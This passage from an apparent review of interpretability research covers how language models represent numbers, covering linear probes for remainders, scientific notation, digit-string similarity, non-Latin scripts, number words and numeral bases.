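| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 98.8% | 98.4% | 84.4% | 95.4% | 92.0% |

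A probe can score well above zero for n mod 8 or n mod 9 without reading the full remainder. One that can read only n mod 4 and guesses the rest would have a kappa of 43% for n mod 8, and one that can read only n mod 3 would have 25% for n mod 9. So Mamba-2.8B's 30.6% for n mod 9 reflects little beyond n mod 3. The negative values probably arise because numbers of similar size have similar embeddings. A probe that relies on a number's neighbours will get n mod 7 wrong, since 346 and 348 have different remainders from 347.

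The prediction from base ten holds for 7 in every model except DeepSeek-V3, but it fails for 3 in most of them. Fu and colleagues say that these remainders become readable in larger or newer models, but size alone doesn't explain the results for 3, because Mamba-2.8B did far better than Falcon-Mamba-7B. The results for 4 and 8 suggest that a remainder can become readable even if its divisor has no coprime factors, although these models learned from text, not only from sums.

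A model can't get a number's remainder on division by 3 just by storing its digits separately. The remainder equals that of the digit sum, so 347 leaves 2, as does 3 + 4 + 7 = 14. If each digit has its own part of the vector, a linear probe scores each possible remainder by adding one contribution per digit. Among the nine numbers with a given hundreds digit and with tens and units digits of 0, 1 or 2, each remainder occurs once with every tens digit and once with every units digit. The total score of the nine right answers therefore includes every contribution from these tens and units digits exactly once. So does the total score of the nine answers that are one too high. The two totals are equal, so the right answer can't score highest in all nine cases.

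For the numbers 0 to 999, this argument caps accuracy at 91%, a kappa of about 86%. Mamba-2.8B, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3 all exceed that, so they must contain something beyond a separate code for each digit, such as a circle of period 3.

Fu and colleagues don't explain where it comes from. People's preferences for certain numbers could contribute, since Pajot and colleagues found that people favour multiples of 3, though not multiples of 7. The numbers 7, 14, 21 and 28 might still appear in similar contexts because they count the days in whole weeks, but this would hardly help with a number like 347. For DeepSeek-V3, training on more mathematics or code seems a likelier explanation, because a model that often has to test divisibility would benefit from these features. Comparing checkpoints of one large model before and after such training would test this.

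Fu and colleagues also probed seven of the models, all except DeepSeek-V3, on numbers up to 999,999, using a middle layer's hidden state at the last token. Kappa was at least 97.7% for 2, 5 and 10 and between 88.4% and 99.0% for 1000, but near zero for 7. The results for 2, 5 and 10 are unsurprising because the last token usually contains the final digits. The result for 1000 is more significant because the last token can contain fewer than three digits, and the model then has to bring in information from an earlier token.

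### Plain and scientific notation

The base is only one part of notation. People also write 570 as 5.7 × 10², and a feature that represents magnitude should be the same for both. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested this in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, by training linear probes to predict a number's logarithm from the hidden state at its last token.

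In Mistral 7B, a probe trained on both plain numbers and scientific notation explained more than 99.8% of the variance, with a median error of about 2.3%. But a probe trained only on plain numbers explained just 56% of the variance for scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% for plain numbers. So there is a direction that orders both kinds by size, but much of the information a probe can use is specific to one notation. For example, a probe trained on plain numbers might rely on their length, which doesn't help with 5.7 × 10².

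The shared direction can't come from the embeddings alone, because a number in scientific notation spans several tokens. The model has to combine the 5.7 with the exponent, and Yuchi and colleagues found that probes for scientific notation worked best in layers near the output. Their prompts were very uniform, though, and on numbers in real scientific papers the probe explained only 51% of the variance, with a median error of 19%.

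The models also made little use of the information the probes found. When asked which of two numbers in different notations was larger, Mistral 7B was right 50.0% of the time, although a probe could predict the answer from the model's hidden states with 96.4% accuracy. All the models could compare numbers written in the same notation. A shared magnitude feature is evidently not enough for a model to treat two notations as equivalent.

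*Beyond the Readout* (2026) studied models that take several kinds of input, such as images and text. It reports that when a model reaches the same numbers by different routes, the changes from one number to another match after rotation and rescaling. This may be why a probe trained on one format can fail on another, as the two formats could have the same structure but point in different directions.

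### Numbers as strings

A number is also a string of digits, so numbers that are far apart in size, such as 347 and 947, can differ in only one character. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with a distance based on logarithms and with edit distance, the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other.

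On average, logarithmic distance explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Edit distance explained 31% when the prompt marked the numbers as strings and 16% when it marked them as integers. Both distances still explained some of the variance under either prompt.

Digits influence these models even though most of them have a single token for each number in this range. Marjieh and colleagues say that all six do, but this is doubtful for Mixtral, since its sister model Mistral 7B splits numbers into single digits. The others must have learned from text that 347 and 947 share two digits, which fits the separate digit codes that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B. Numbers that differ in one digit would share the rest of their code, so what Marjieh and colleagues call string similarity may be the same structure that others call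 a digit code.

They also trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one to predict logarithmic distance and the other to predict edit distance. The first probe's output correlated at 0.92 with logarithmic distance but also at 0.39 with edit distance, although some overlap is unavoidable because the two distances are related. The mixture also affected the model's choices. On questions such as whether 685 or 791 parts per million is closer to 785, Llama 3.1 8B chose the number with more matching digits 37% of the time, compared with 0.02% for GPT-4o.

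For Llama 3.1 70B, logarithmic distance explained 78% of the variance in base 10 but only 34% when the prompt said that the numbers were in base 4. The share explained by edit distance rose from 11% to 37%. This suggests that the model's ability to compare numbers by size depends heavily on familiar notation, and that it compares characters instead when the notation is rare.

### Other scripts, number words and other bases

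Changing the script keeps base ten but replaces the digits. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), which also reported how Gemini splits numbers, tested four large models on 336 arithmetic problems written in 20 scripts besides the usual one. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 66% to 87%. They could usually name the script and convert its numerals to ordinary digits, and they did much better when the prompt listed which digit corresponds to which. So they had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it automatically.

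The tokenizer may be part of the reason, because accuracy was lower in scripts that needed more tokens per digit. But accuracy still differed between scripts after Reddy and colleagues controlled for this. The usual digits make up about 72% of all digits in the text collections they examined, while many of the other scripts make up less than 1% each. These results concern answers rather than internal features, but they suggest that what a model learns about the token 7 does not fully transfer to another symbol for seven, even though both belong to decimal systems.

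Number words seem to share more with ordinary digits. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) cites earlier findings that one circuit handles both digits and Spanish number words, and that models map numeric and verbal sums into a common space in their middle layers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested models that turn a whole passage into a single vector, and found slightly higher accuracy with "twenty-four" than with "24", but low accuracy with both.

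Recent models can also learn number names they have never seen. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) invented six languages, gave two Claude models a few dozen examples from each, such as the names for 1 to 30, and then asked for the names of 500 other numbers. Sonnet 4.5 did poorly. Opus 4.8 made almost no mistakes, and Li and Sproat traced the few it made to bugs in their own test. But all six languages were decimal, so a model could map the new words onto a system it already knew.

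*Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested models on linguistics competition puzzles about languages that count in fives, sixes, eights, twenties or twenty-fours. In a simpler control test with abstract symbols in place of words, GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem, whatever the base. This doesn't show that the models have features for base 6 or base 20, because solving a puzzle step by step doesn't require number embeddings with periods that match the base.

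Natural languages offer little opportunity to train a model on a base other than 10. *Annotating and Inferring Compositional Structures in Numeral Systems Across Languages* (2025) collected the numbers from 1 to 40 in 25 languages and found that most were decimal. Three combined base 5 with base 10, and two kept an older system based on 20 alongside a decimal one.

Researchers could instead rewrite the numbers in ordinary text in base 15 and retrain a model, but the usefulness of this test would depend on the tokenizer. If every number up to 999 still had its own token and appeared in the same places, the change would only rename the tokens, and training would produce the same embeddings for them, apart from any influence of longer numbers. The text would also still reflect people's habit of rounding in base 10, so a number they had rounded to 350 would now be written 185. To isolate the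 effect of the written base, the experiment would need a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits.
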